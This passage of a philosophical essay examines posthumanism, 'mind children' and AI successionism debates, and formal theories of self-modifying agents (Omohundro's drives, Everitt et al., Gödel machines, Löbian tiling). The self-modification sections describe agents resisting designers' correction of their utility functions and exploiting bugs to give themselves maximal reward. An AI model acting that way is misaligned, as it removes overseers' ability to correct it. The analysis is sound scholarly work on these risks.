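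Deutsch's argument starts from the reach of human explanations. People who evolved to survive on the savannah have worked out why stars shine, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for it. Deutsch thinks any limit to this ability would be arbitrary. If humans could never understand something in nature, it would be no different for us from the supernatural, which he sees no reason to believe in. If he is right, Vinge's comparison with animals fails, because people differ from dogs in being able to create explanations, and a superintelligence would have no further step of that kind to take.

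Deutsch also relies on the universality of computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine *U* that can imitate any other computing machine *M*, if it receives a description *m* of that machine along with the input *x*:

*U*(*m*, *x*) = *M*(*x*)

Whenever *M* produces an answer, *U* produces the same one, given enough time and memory. So if posthuman minds are computations, an ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could compute anything they could. A person with enough time and paper could carry out the same steps by hand.

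A person can carry out the steps of a computation without understanding it. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word. Someone who did one of these every second would need more than 6,000 years to finish, and still wouldn't know why the model produced that word. Universality is also very common, and even a system that explains nothing can have it. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules.

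Deutsch accepts that a universal computer isn't necessarily an explainer. He thinks explaining depends on running the right kind of program, which nobody yet knows how to write. His conclusion therefore rests on the argument about reach, which is suggestive but not decisive. Noam Chomsky has pointed out that rats can learn many mazes but not one that requires them to turn right at every prime number. Nothing about that maze is supernatural. Deutsch can say that rats aren't explainers at all, but he needs a reason to think all explainers are equal, and the successes of human science so far don't provide one.

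Suppose the simplest explanation of some phenomenon involved a million conditions that one had to keep in mind all at once. Deutsch would call this a limit of memory and say that people could overcome it by altering their brains. That may be true, but people who enlarged their memories that much might no longer be human. The claim that humans can understand everything would then be a claim about their descendants. Experiments that teach people concepts discovered by machines can test particular cases, but not the universal claim.

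Even if Deutsch is entirely right, his bound differs from Davidson's because it concerns what explainers can understand, not whether every agent must be an explainer. His view is also compatible with most of what Roden says about hyperplastic agents, since people might explain such an agent as a physical system without mentioning beliefs or desires.

### Roden's reply about the interpreter

Roden directs his reply mainly at Brandom. According to Brandom, the rules of reasoning are implicit in what people do. Roden asks what makes it the case that people are following one rule rather than another, and takes an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers so far fit addition, but they also fit an operation that Kripke calls "quus":

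*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Her past behaviour doesn't show which rule she has been following. Asking what she would say about larger numbers doesn't settle it either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Her dispositions alone don't show whether an odd answer is a mistake in addition or a correct use of some other rule.

Brandom agrees with all of this, and tries to solve the problem by adding other people's responses. A ticket collector lets in people with tickets and turns away the rest, and treating the ticket as permission makes it permission. Brandom accepts that language users evolved from creatures without language, so he needs this to work for those creatures. Following Anandi Hattiangadi, Roden objects that the collector's behaviour is as ambiguous as the adder's. Letting in a ticket holder fits the rule that all ticket holders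 may enter, the rule that only people born within five miles may enter, and, if the collector is making a mistake, even the rule that nobody may enter. We could say that the collector judges the ticket holder to be entitled to enter, but that would assume the kind of thought Brandom set out to explain.

Roden thinks Brandom's best remaining option is to say that behaviour follows a rule if a competent interpreter would read it that way. Brandom's own objection to Dennett then applies to this theory, because it relies on an interpreter whose competence it doesn't explain. As Roden puts it in the 2018 paper, the theory accounts for the subject who takes part in the practice only by presupposing a second subject who interprets it. Unless we know what interpreters could be like, we can't tell what they could interpret, so we can't use the theory to say in advance which agents are possible.

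The blog post *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (Divine Curation, 2020) defends Brandom by suggesting that rules need only be definite enough. Past behaviour rules out some interpretations, and dispositions and other people's reactions rule out more. Similarly, earlier cases limit what a judge can reasonably take a law to mean without completely fixing its meaning, and each new decision makes the law more definite. Brandom's later book on Hegel, *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), describes how people can look back over the uses of a concept and find in them a rule that gradually became clearer.

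This is a good answer to the demand for perfectly definite rules, a demand nobody could meet. Scientists' data also always fit infinitely many possible laws, and no one concludes that there are no laws of nature. But the defence has to say when a rule is definite enough. If a rule is definite enough when a competent interpreter can use it, Roden's problem returns, though in a less damaging form.

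### A fact about agents or about us

Roden's reply is effective against premise 2 of the argument for bounded posthumanism. If nobody can explain how reasoning creatures arise from unreasoning ones, or what an interpreter must be like, reflecting on human practices won't tell us what every possible agent is like. The reply doesn't refute premise 1. People knew that fire needs air long before they knew about oxygen, and agents could likewise need a community even though no one can explain why. But people had the evidence of many fires going out, whereas we know of only one species that gives reasons in language. Roden himself calls the appeal to interpreters unilluminating, not false. He can conclude that we have no good reason to expect posthumans to be reasoners, but not that some wouldn't be.

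Suppose a colony of machines on an asteroid mined metal, repaired itself and moved out of the way of approaching rocks, but never did anything we could interpret as giving a reason. Davidson and Brandom would deny that it acted on reasons of its own, and Roden would call it an agent. All three could agree about everything the colony did and would do, and still disagree about the word "agent". To that extent, the bound is a fact about how we use that word. It does hold for a narrower group, those who make assertions and promises, because nobody can make a promise without being answerable for it. Posthumans might not belong to that group.

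Whether anything could do what the colony does without reasoning roughly as we do is still an open question, and not just one about words. Maintaining a mine may not require such reasoning, but designing new processors probably would. One machine would have to report that a part was three millimetres wide, others would rely on the report, and if it was false they would have to trace the fault and trust that machine less in future. This is close to Brandom's game. But evolution produced eyes and brains without any reports or reasons, so a colony with enough time might produce new processors the same way.

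## The case for continuity with machines as descendants

Some writers tie posthumans to us by their origin rather than, as Davidson and Brandom do, by how they would reason. On this view, intelligent machines would be humanity's children, and a world full of them would continue the human line even if no humans were left. Descent in this wide sense is compatible with any amount of change, so these writers also need to say what the children would inherit, and they disagree about it.

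### What the children would inherit

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the view its name in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Genes carried almost everything that defined the earliest organisms, whereas humans also depend on a growing stock of cultural information in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Moravec notes that this culture still can't survive without biological people, but that machines do more to maintain it every year. He predicts that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next and no longer depend on DNA.

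On this view, machines are our descendants because they inherit our culture. Moravec accepts that they may be inhuman in the details of their bodies and minds, and he expects their world to differ from the living world as much as the living world differs from the lifeless chemistry before it. It is hard to see how much of our culture could survive a change that large. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) suggests a different source of likeness, a loose parallel between the development of robots and the evolution of animals. He compares the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates and expects later ones to learn like mammals. But if machines came to think like us by following a similar path, the likeness would be convergent, as with the wings of bats and birds, rather than inherited from us.

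In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, takes up Moravec's phrase and answers the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children." In his account, people would replace their worn-out organs, then extend and replace each part of the brain until nothing biological remained. He says a brain transplant wouldn't work because the patient would lose the knowledge and processes that make up a person's identity. Gradual replacement could preserve them, so Minsky sees little sense in talking of "us" and "them". There may not be much knowledge to preserve. Minsky cites Thomas Landauer's finding that people retain at most about two bits a second. At that rate, a person learning for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would take in about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.

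People who turned themselves into machines in this way would keep their own memories, which is a strong tie to their human origins. Minsky also uses "mind-children" for new minds that people build, but he leaves open what those minds should know and who should decide. They would be connected to us because people made them, and through whatever their makers chose to pass on. He thinks they could think a million times faster than we do. At that speed a mind would experience more than 2,700 years in one of our days, so anything it had inherited might soon be a small part of what it knew.

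The economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs will literally be our descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he uses "genes" for whatever codes for the behaviour of a person and their descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs human tendencies, such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these on. For Hanson, AIs are connected to us by inherited culture, which includes shared values at the start. He doesn't require those values to stay the same, since he wants artificial descendants to be free to choose what they become.

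Hanson defends his use of the word "descendants" in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. He says that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is something that was caused by an earlier, similar thing and tends to cause more things like itself. This definition is so broad that if you kick a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, the other pebbles are technically your descendants. Hanson accepts this, but says that they share few of your features and their line soon ends. One reader of the post replied that very few evolutionary biologists would use the word this way.

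Hanson grades descendants by how many features they inherit, how much they need our support, how little they harm other descendants and how widely they are likely to spread. His argument depends on these grades, and descent itself adds nothing to them, so he could give up the word "descendant" without losing much. In the sense that matters to Hanson, a machine is close kin to us only if it inherits a great deal from us, and its successors will be close kin only if they keep that inheritance.

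*Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* attributes Hanson's optimism to the assumption that AIs will start out somewhat like humans and will retain many aspects of us even when they have become very strange. The first half has some evidence behind it, because foundation models learn mostly from human writing. The second half is a prediction, and Sutton, another advocate of machine successors, gives a reason to doubt it. In *The future of AI*, he expects AI to move from learning from human data to learning from its own experience. If he is right, the main way machines now inherit human culture will become less important.

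Hanson also argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, and that future AIs are descendants because they don't exist yet. But descendants can also be rivals. Minsky mentions that evolution may favour offspring that don't have to compete with living parents, citing a Mediterranean octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves to death. So even if machines are our descendants, they might still compete with us once they exist.

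Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, cares less about inheritance than Hanson does. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he argues for succession in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
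4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AIs or augmented humans will inevitably succeed present people. His fourth step, that the most intelligent beings gain power, is doubtful, since the cleverest people don't generally run human societies, though a much larger difference in intelligence might matter more. All four steps concern who will hold power. Even if they are right, they don't show that the holders will be our kin, since a conquering army also succeeds the government it defeats.

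Sutton finds a closer connection in design. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make more of themselves without understanding how they work. He expects designed intelligences to replace them and design others in turn. Present AI systems don't fit this contrast between replication and design very well, because engineers can train a foundation model without knowing how its weights produce what it does, much as people can have children without knowing how their bodies work.

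Sutton bases the tie between humans and machines on causal origin, and says that whether we call the machines our offspring is "our choice". This is partly like adoption, where the parents' decision that a child is theirs matters a great deal but doesn't change what the child inherited. Sutton doesn't base the tie on shared values. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel also pointed out that kinship is no reason for comfort, because the Nazis were human too.

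### Technology in human origins

Another argument for continuity is that if technology helped to make human beings, then technical change is how our kind has always come about, and a technical future would continue that process.

The best evidence for the premise is that dairy farming spread the ability to digest milk in adulthood. In Europeans this ability usually comes from one small change in the DNA near the gene for lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, while some East African herders have different changes with the same effect. So the trait arose more than once, in populations with the same technology. Archaeologists have found traces of milk in European pots thousands of years older than the spread of the trait, so people took up dairying first and their bodies changed later.

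Terrence Deacon argues that early symbol use favoured brains better at learning symbols. If he is right, human practices shaped the evolution of the mind as well as the gut. His argument is less certain because archaeologists cannot recover early speech as they can milk fats. Stone tools are older than farming and probably older than full language. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* suggests that *Homo habilis*, which used stone tools to scrape meat from bones, could count as a rudimentary cyborg.

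Several philosophers have made this history central to what humans are. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Andy Clark argues that human brains are unusually good at making tools part of their own problem-solving. For example, people asked whether they know the time often say yes before looking at their watch. In the first volume of *Technics and Time* (1994), Bernard Stiegler adds a third kind of memory, stored in objects, to those of the genes and the individual nervous system. A worked flint preserves something of the gestures that made it, so a person who never met the maker can learn from it. Stiegler thinks humans came into being along with this external memory, rather than being complete before they picked up tools.

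The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles also holds that humans and their technologies have developed together, but in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) she describes her horror at Moravec's proposal that people could move their minds into computers. The proposal treats a mind as information that happens to be in a body, whereas Hayles sees the long history of tool use as a history of bodies that use tools. Someone can therefore accept the argument from human origins and still deny that a program without a body would continue the human line.

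Roden also accepts the premise but denies that it rules out a break. He argues that a history of change inside the human system is no evidence that nothing could leave it. People have always migrated, and until 1961 every human journey had ended on or near the Earth's surface, but this didn't show that nobody could go into space.

The history even gives a reason to expect the machine case to be different. In every past case, technology acted on creatures who went on having and raising children. Deacon points out that languages also had to adapt to brains, because a language that children couldn't learn would die with its speakers. Everything in human culture has had to pass through human minds, most of it through the minds of the young, and this has kept culture within certain limits. Moravec looks forward to a culture that can evolve independently of human biology and its limitations, but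 that would remove a constraint that has held human culture together.

### What many small steps leave behind

Defenders of continuity can reply that the change would still be gradual. Each generation of machines would closely resemble the one that built it, just as Minsky's patients would wake from each operation feeling much the same. If no single step is a break, there may seem to be no break at all.

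But small losses build up along a lineage, just as they do when an agent keeps altering its own beliefs. If each generation keeps 99% of what it inherits, with every feature equally and independently at risk, about half of the original features remain after 69 generations, 37% after 100, and less than 1% after 500. A lineage that kept 99.9% each time would still have less than 1% left after 5,000 generations. Five hundred human generations take about 12,500 years, but machines that replaced themselves every month would go through 500 generations in about 42 years.

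Neighbouring members of such a series are 99% alike, while the first and last have almost nothing in common. The last machine still descends from the first through an unbroken causal chain, but small steps don't guarantee that the two will be alike.

Biologists have found cases in which both ends of a chain are alive at once. The greenish warbler, a small songbird, lives in a ring of forests around the Tibetan Plateau. The birds' songs change gradually from south to north along each side of the ring, and neighbouring populations can interbreed. In Siberia, where the two sides meet, the two populations sing differently and rarely mate with each other. Later genetic work found signs of past gaps in the ring, so the example is imperfect, but it shows that small differences between neighbours can add up to a difference between species.

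The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined similar chains for a single person in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, scientists replace a larger share of his cells in each successive case, from none in the first to all in the last, which produces an exact copy of Greta Garbo. The woman in the last case is clearly someone else, yet it is hard to believe that replacing a few more cells at some point would make the difference between Parfit's surviving and his dying. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases there is no hidden fact about whether the person would be him.

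If small steps from human to machine proved that the last machine was still human, the same steps traced backward would prove that the first human was already a machine, so the argument does not establish either conclusion.

Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Two stages of a life are connected to the extent that direct links, such as memories and persisting intentions, join them. They are continuous if overlapping chains of strong connections join them, where strong means at least half the number of links that usually hold from one day to the next. Connectedness comes in degrees and can fade to nothing even as continuity persists through any number of links. If we apply these terms to lineages, distant machines could be continuous with us without being connected to us. Advocates of mind children tend to describe connectedness when what they offer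 is continuity.

Two of the assumptions behind this arithmetic are open to challenge, however. One is that losses fall evenly across the inheritance. Suppose instead that machines protect 40% of it completely, and all losses come from the other 60%. The first generation could still lose 1% of the whole, as before, but 51% would remain after 100 generations, and the share would never fall below 40%. An observer who compared only neighbouring early generations couldn't tell this lineage from the one that ends with almost nothing.

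Lost features can also return. If each generation loses 1% of the original features it has but recovers 4% of those missing, the share it has settles at 80%, where losses and recoveries are equal. Human languages rarely recover what they lose, but machines could have the whole archive of human writing to draw on. They would need a reason to consult it, and it would restore some features better than others. A successor could relearn chemistry from it, but reading about love doesn't necessarily make a reader feel it.

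In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) adopts Parfit's idea that connectedness comes in degrees and argues that it tends to decay, citing the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If *C* learns about *A* only through *B*, then *C* can't contain more information about *A* than *B* does. But the theorem allows information to pass on without loss, as when a computer copies a file perfectly. The theorem also doesn't apply if *C* can consult a record of *A* directly, as a machine with an archive could. It therefore supports the claim of decay only for machines that alter what they inherit and never consult a record of the original.

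Hendrycks also proposes a way to measure how strongly an entity carries a given identity. If the pieces of information in the pattern are independent, its connectedness is

*c* = (1/*H*) × the sum of *h*(*X*)/*n*(*X*)

The sum runs over every piece *X* that the entity shares with the pattern, where *h*(*X*) is the information in the piece, *n*(*X*) is the number of entities that carry it, and *H* is the total information in the pattern. An entity gets full credit for a private memory that only it holds, and a quarter of the credit for one that four entities hold. This suits Hendrycks's aim of telling individuals apart. But a machine that shared English and arithmetic with a billion others would get almost no credit for either, and these are the sort of things Moravec and Hanson expect it to inherit. We would need a different measure, one that counts what members of a lineage share, to find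 out whether the lineage has stayed human. Experiments with models trained on other models' output can estimate some of the losses directly.

### The dispute over AI successionism

In 2025 and 2026, a view previously held mostly by roboticists and futurists became a public controversy under the name "AI successionism". The journalist Sigal Samuel uses the term for the belief that AI is our rightful heir and that we should hand the world over to it, even if humanity dies out as a result. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, she reports on a symposium about "worthy successors" attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The organisers allowed her to name only the keynote speakers.

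Advocates differ about what would make a successor worthy. Faggella, in *Martin Rees*, presents the British astronomer as seeing humanity as a stepping stone that should give way to machines if they are conscious. Faggella, in *Robin Hanson*, reports that Hanson wants a successor to be adaptive, because he thinks our civilisation is losing this quality and will probably collapse. Neither requires a successor to resemble humans. A conscious, adaptive visitor from another galaxy would meet both requirements, so this part of the case for succession doesn't need machines to be our descendants.

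Samuel objects that successionists talk as if value could be measured from no one's point of view, when value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to humans. This is a good reply to Sutton, who asks us to take the point of view of the universe, because the universe doesn't have one. It is a less effective reply to Rees, because things could matter to conscious machines too. Samuel grants successionists one point, that people can't be expected to look the same in a thousand or a million years.

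In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit attributes the view's appeal to the discomfort of working on a technology that one believes may be catastrophic. Believing that our replacement would be good relieves this discomfort, so he expects such beliefs to spread. He thinks they will draw on existing ideas, including those that dwell on the worst in humanity and make its end seem less of a loss. This may well be why some advocates hold the view, but the view could still be correct.

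The statistician Olle Häggström, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also criticised successionism in 2026. The philosopher Émile Torres agrees with Häggström and Samuel in opposing it but thinks their label is misleading. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two kinds of successor. Some people want posthumans to be extensions of us, created when we merge with machines or upload our minds. Successionists want to build autonomous machines from scratch, which would displace us as an invasive species displaces the natives of an island. Torres argues that both groups favour human extinction, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary people who took up resources, and that reporting only on successionists makes the first group look harmless.

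Torres says that machines built from scratch would not be evolutionarily related to us, which contradicts Hanson. Much of this disagreement is about the word "descendant". The machines would have no human genes but would still be wide descendants. The substantial difference between Torres's two groups is that an extension would begin as a particular person, with that person's memories and attachments. A language model is trained on the writing of millions of people but does not begin with the memories and attachments of any one of them.

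That difference is large at the start, but small changes accumulate in both cases. An uploaded person who kept 99% of their remaining original traits at each of 500 revisions would end up with less of the original person than a newly trained model has of human culture in general. Torres's distinction is therefore between starting points, and it would last only if uploaded people protected what made them human. Sutton's argument for succession doesn't distinguish the two groups, since he expects AIs or augmented humans to take over.

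The bootloader comparison, which both sides now use, shows how little some versions of succession would preserve. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. In a 2017 blog post quoted by The Nation, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that humans could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with it. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that Elon Musk used the same phrase in October 2026, saying that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader. Many readers took this as a wish to replace humanity. A bootloader is the causal origin of everything the computer does next, but the operating system inherits nothing from it, so the comparison poorly suits hopes for mind children in Moravec's or Hanson's sense.

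### What a formal theory of succession proves

Sutton's remark that kinship is our choice has a partial counterpart in mathematics. In *A Structural Framework for Succession*, Shkrob (2026) asks when the facts about how a system changes determine which later system counts as its successor. His main examples are AI systems that engineers copy or retrain, but he intends the theory to cover legal and biological lineages too.

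Shkrob represents a history as a series of states joined by modifications. Each state has a set of "continuations", which can be anything someone wants to track, such as honesty or a legal duty. For each modification *f*, a relation *R* links a continuation before the change to those that count as its descendants afterwards. Shkrob calls a continuation dead along a history if it has no descendant at some stage, preserved if it has exactly one at every stage, and diluted if it always has at least one but sometimes more.

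His central result concerns branching. Suppose a continuation has two descendants that could be swapped, along with everything that follows from each, without changing the structure. Then, under any criterion that uses only the structure, either both are successors or neither is. Shkrob's example comes from algebra. The polynomial *x*² + 1 can't be factored with real coefficients, but with complex numbers it splits into (*x* − *i*) and (*x* + *i*). Exchanging *i* and −*i* throughout leaves the algebra unchanged, so the algebra gives no reason to count only one of them as the successor.

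The proof is short because Shkrob defines a structural criterion as one that such a swap doesn't affect. He acknowledges that the content lies in the definition. The result is still useful for exact copies of an AI. If one copy must take over an authority that only one can hold, people need a rule from outside the structure, such as choosing the copy launched under a certain deployment record. They could also describe the copies in more detail until a difference appears, but someone would then have to justify why that difference should matter.

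None of this shows that calling machines our offspring is a free choice. Human children and AI systems differ in many ways that a reasonable description would include, so no symmetry exchanges them, and without a symmetry the theorem has no consequences. Shkrob also proposes no criterion of succession, leaving users of the theory to decide which differences should count.

The framework has a more surprising limitation for questions about long lineages. Shkrob requires the relations to combine, so that the relation for two modifications in a row is exactly what one gets by following the first and then the second:

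*R*(*f* then *g*) = *R*(*f*) followed by *R*(*g*)

Suppose we count a machine's character as continuing whenever the next version keeps 99% of it. After 500 versions, the last character still counts as a descendant of the first, and if there was exactly one descendant at each stage, the original counts as "preserved". Yet less than 1% of it may be left. The framework tracks Parfit's continuity, and it would track connectedness only if each state also recorded how much of the original remains. Shkrob says that "preserved" describes only the chosen representation, not real properties, so this isn't an error, but a reader who took the word literally would be badly misled.

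His theorems also apply only to descendants of a single predecessor. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it is closer to having millions of predecessors than one. Shkrob outlines an extension to successors formed from several predecessors but proves nothing about them. One could apply the existing theory by treating humanity as a single predecessor, but someone would then have to decide which of humanity's conflicting beliefs and values to include.

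## What a system must leave unchanged when it modifies itself

Small losses add up along a lineage unless something protects what is passed down. People may not be there to protect it, so the outcome could depend on whether a self-modifying system has its own reasons to keep anything. Some part of the system may also have to stay fixed regardless of its goals, because otherwise there would be no single system that had changed.

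### Why an agent would keep its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost every advanced AI system will protect its goals from modification. For example, a program whose only goal is to save endangered languages would refuse to rewrite itself to care only about collecting stamps. It would judge the rewrite by its current goal, and a stamp collector would save no languages, even though the collector would get everything it wanted. The program would accept a faster processor, because that would help it save more languages.

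Omohundro calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. He allows for exceptional systems that would have reason to change their goals. For example, an agent vulnerable to blackmail might serve its present goals better by changing them so that it hated giving in, and making sure everyone knew about the change.

The argument assumes that an agent judges its future by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show how much depends on this. In their model, an agent chooses two things at every step: an action in the world, and either the policy that will choose its next action or the utility function that this policy will serve. A utility function scores each moment from 0 to 1. The agent adds up the scores, with later ones counting for less:

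total value = *u*₁ + *γu*₂ + *γ*²*u*₃ + …

Here *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the scores at successive steps, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1, so the total can never exceed 1/(1 − *γ*). Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of predicting and scoring the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself.
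- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts the actions of the policy it will really have.

Their example is a chess program whose text interface has a bug that lets the program set its own utility to 1 forever. If *γ* is 0.9 and playing well earns 0.6 a step, playing well earns a total of 6. The hedonistic agent values the altered future at 10, the highest possible total, so it exploits the bug. The realistic agent predicts that its altered self would have no reason to play well. If careless play earned 0.1 a step, the realistic agent would value that future at 1 and leave its utility function alone. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well in either case and values both futures at 6, so it might make the change by accident.

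Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function. At each step, choosing a policy that would do worse after some observation would lower the expected value of the agent's present choice, so an optimal agent wouldn't choose it. Hibbard had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition, so their theorem holds even if the agent breaks ties at random.

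All three agents could be equally intelligent, so intelligence alone does not protect a goal. The theorem also allows the realistic agent to replace its code, memory and methods, as long as the new ones serve the old utility function equally well. The agent may even tamper with the chessboard program to receive rewards without winning, because that changes the input to the utility function but not the function itself.

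Keeping a goal unchanged can also be a problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent may prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning.

### Changing only on proof

The model assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. This is a strong assumption for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to predict. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent's models must fit inside the environment they describe, so it can't simulate everything, including itself, in full detail. But one can often prove facts about a program without running it, just as one can prove that a sum of even numbers is even without adding any particular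 numbers.

Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent on this principle. A Gödel machine starts with a program for its task, which may be a poor one, and with a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever it knows about the environment, and a utility function that takes account of the cost of computing. It works as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them.
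2. It looks for a proof that making a certain rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite.
4. The new code takes over, with whatever proof searcher the rewrite has left in it.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching for something better. The proof must therefore show that making the rewrite now is worth more than continuing to search, which keeps the machine from accepting the first small gain it finds.

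A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself. Schmidhuber's historical essay *2006* (2007) adds that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be the best one available. For example, a machine with one minute left to finish a calculation might do well to delete the searcher to free memory. The machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only if it "can prove that the rewrite is useful according to the present utility function" (Schmidhuber, quoted in *Model-based Utility Functions*). It could therefore replace all of its original code, provided it first proved that each replacement was useful.

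The machine must pass up improvements that it can't prove to be improvements, and Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. People adopt most improvements on the evidence of trials, which weakens Schmidhuber's argument that this limit shouldn't worry us because people can't do much either where no proof exists. Engineers adopted jet engines without a proof that they were better than propellers, and the Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests rather than proof.

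### Trusting a successor as strong as oneself

Proof is even harder to rely on when the new version will keep making decisions by proof. In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes tiling agents as agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like repeated tiles on a plane. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* raises the question of how the original agent could trust a series of such successors to keep goals like its own. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to such trust.

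Suppose that a parent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, using a set of axioms and rules *T*. It wants to build a child that follows the same rule with the same *T*, but that will learn things the parent doesn't know. The parent knows that the child will do something, say *b*, only if *T* proves that *b* is safe. To conclude that *b* will actually be safe, the parent must also prove this:

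If *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.

Löb's theorem implies that *T* can prove the statement only if *T* can already prove that *b* is safe, even though the parent relies on *T* for all its own decisions. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *S* be "*b* is safe", and suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*".

1. Let *L* be the sentence "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*". Gödel's methods allow us to construct such a sentence.
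2. If *T* proves *L*, then *T* also proves that it proves *L*. Putting these together, *T* proves *S*.
3. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *S*".
4. Combining this with the supposition, *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*", which is *L* itself.
5. So *T* proves *L*, and by step 2 it proves *S*.

To approve the child in this way, the parent would therefore have to prove in advance that everything the child might do is safe. There would then be little point in building a child that could decide for itself.

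A parent can avoid the problem by giving its child weaker axioms. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₅ can trust a child that uses *T*₄, which can trust one that uses *T*₃. But the fifth descendant has only *T*₀ and can't build a child that it can trust in this way. Each generation would also have to reason more weakly than its parent, even though the lineage was supposed to improve itself.

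The obstacle limits what the parent can prove about the child, but it doesn't make the child dangerous. An exact copy of the parent, in the same situation, would be just as safe as the parent. An agent that insisted on proof might keep its goals by never building a successor.

Agents that trust their successors too easily face a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, no matter when. The agent reasons that it needn't press the button today because its successor will make sure it gets pressed. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

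The more promising approach is to stop requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong hadn't shown that such agents would tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it made its observations. Some idealised agents can therefore avoid the obstacle, but agents that require proof still face it.

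People trust each other in much the same way. Mathematicians accept each other's theorems without a proof that their shared axioms are consistent. But a chain of probable judgments is weaker than a chain of proofs, because if each rewrite carries even a tiny risk of damaging the agent's goals, the risk builds up over many rewrites. A realistic agent would therefore have a reason to make fewer rewrites or to check each one more carefully.

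### Perrier's algebra of self-modification

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Elija Perrier (2026) asks whether a system that could rewrite everything, including the tests by which it recognises itself, would still be one system. He argues that every modification must leave something unchanged, because otherwise nothing would make the later system a modified version of the earlier one. For example, John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton copies its own description without rewriting it. Perrier calls the unchanged part a "supplement", a term he takes from the philosopher Jacques Derrida.

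He represents a system's possible states as independent directions in a space, and what happens to the system as operators on that space, which one can write as matrices. Three operators matter:

- The update operator *U* changes the state of the system.
- The difference operator *D* gives each part a different number, so that the parts can be told apart.
- The self-representation operator *R* builds the system's description of itself out of *D*.

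The commutator of two operators measures whether their order matters:

[*X*, *Y*] = *XY* − *YX*

If the commutator of two operators is zero, they commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. A projector Π keeps one part of the state and removes the rest, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once (Π² = Π). If Π commutes with the update operator *U*, updating never mixes the part Π keeps with the part it removes. Perrier treats the updated system as the same one if the update preserves a part in this way. Every update trivially preserves the whole space and the empty part, so he requires a projector that keeps something and removes something.

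Some updates preserve no such part. One is a rotation of the real plane by 90 degrees:

*U*(*x*, *y*) = (−*y*, *x*)

A non-trivial projector on the plane keeps a line through the origin, but this 90-degree rotation turns every such line into the one perpendicular to it, so no non-trivial projector commutes with the rotation. But the rotation keeps every point at the same distance from the origin, and applying it four times returns every point to its starting position. Because a projector can represent only a part of the space, Perrier's test can miss a distance or a repeating cycle that persists.

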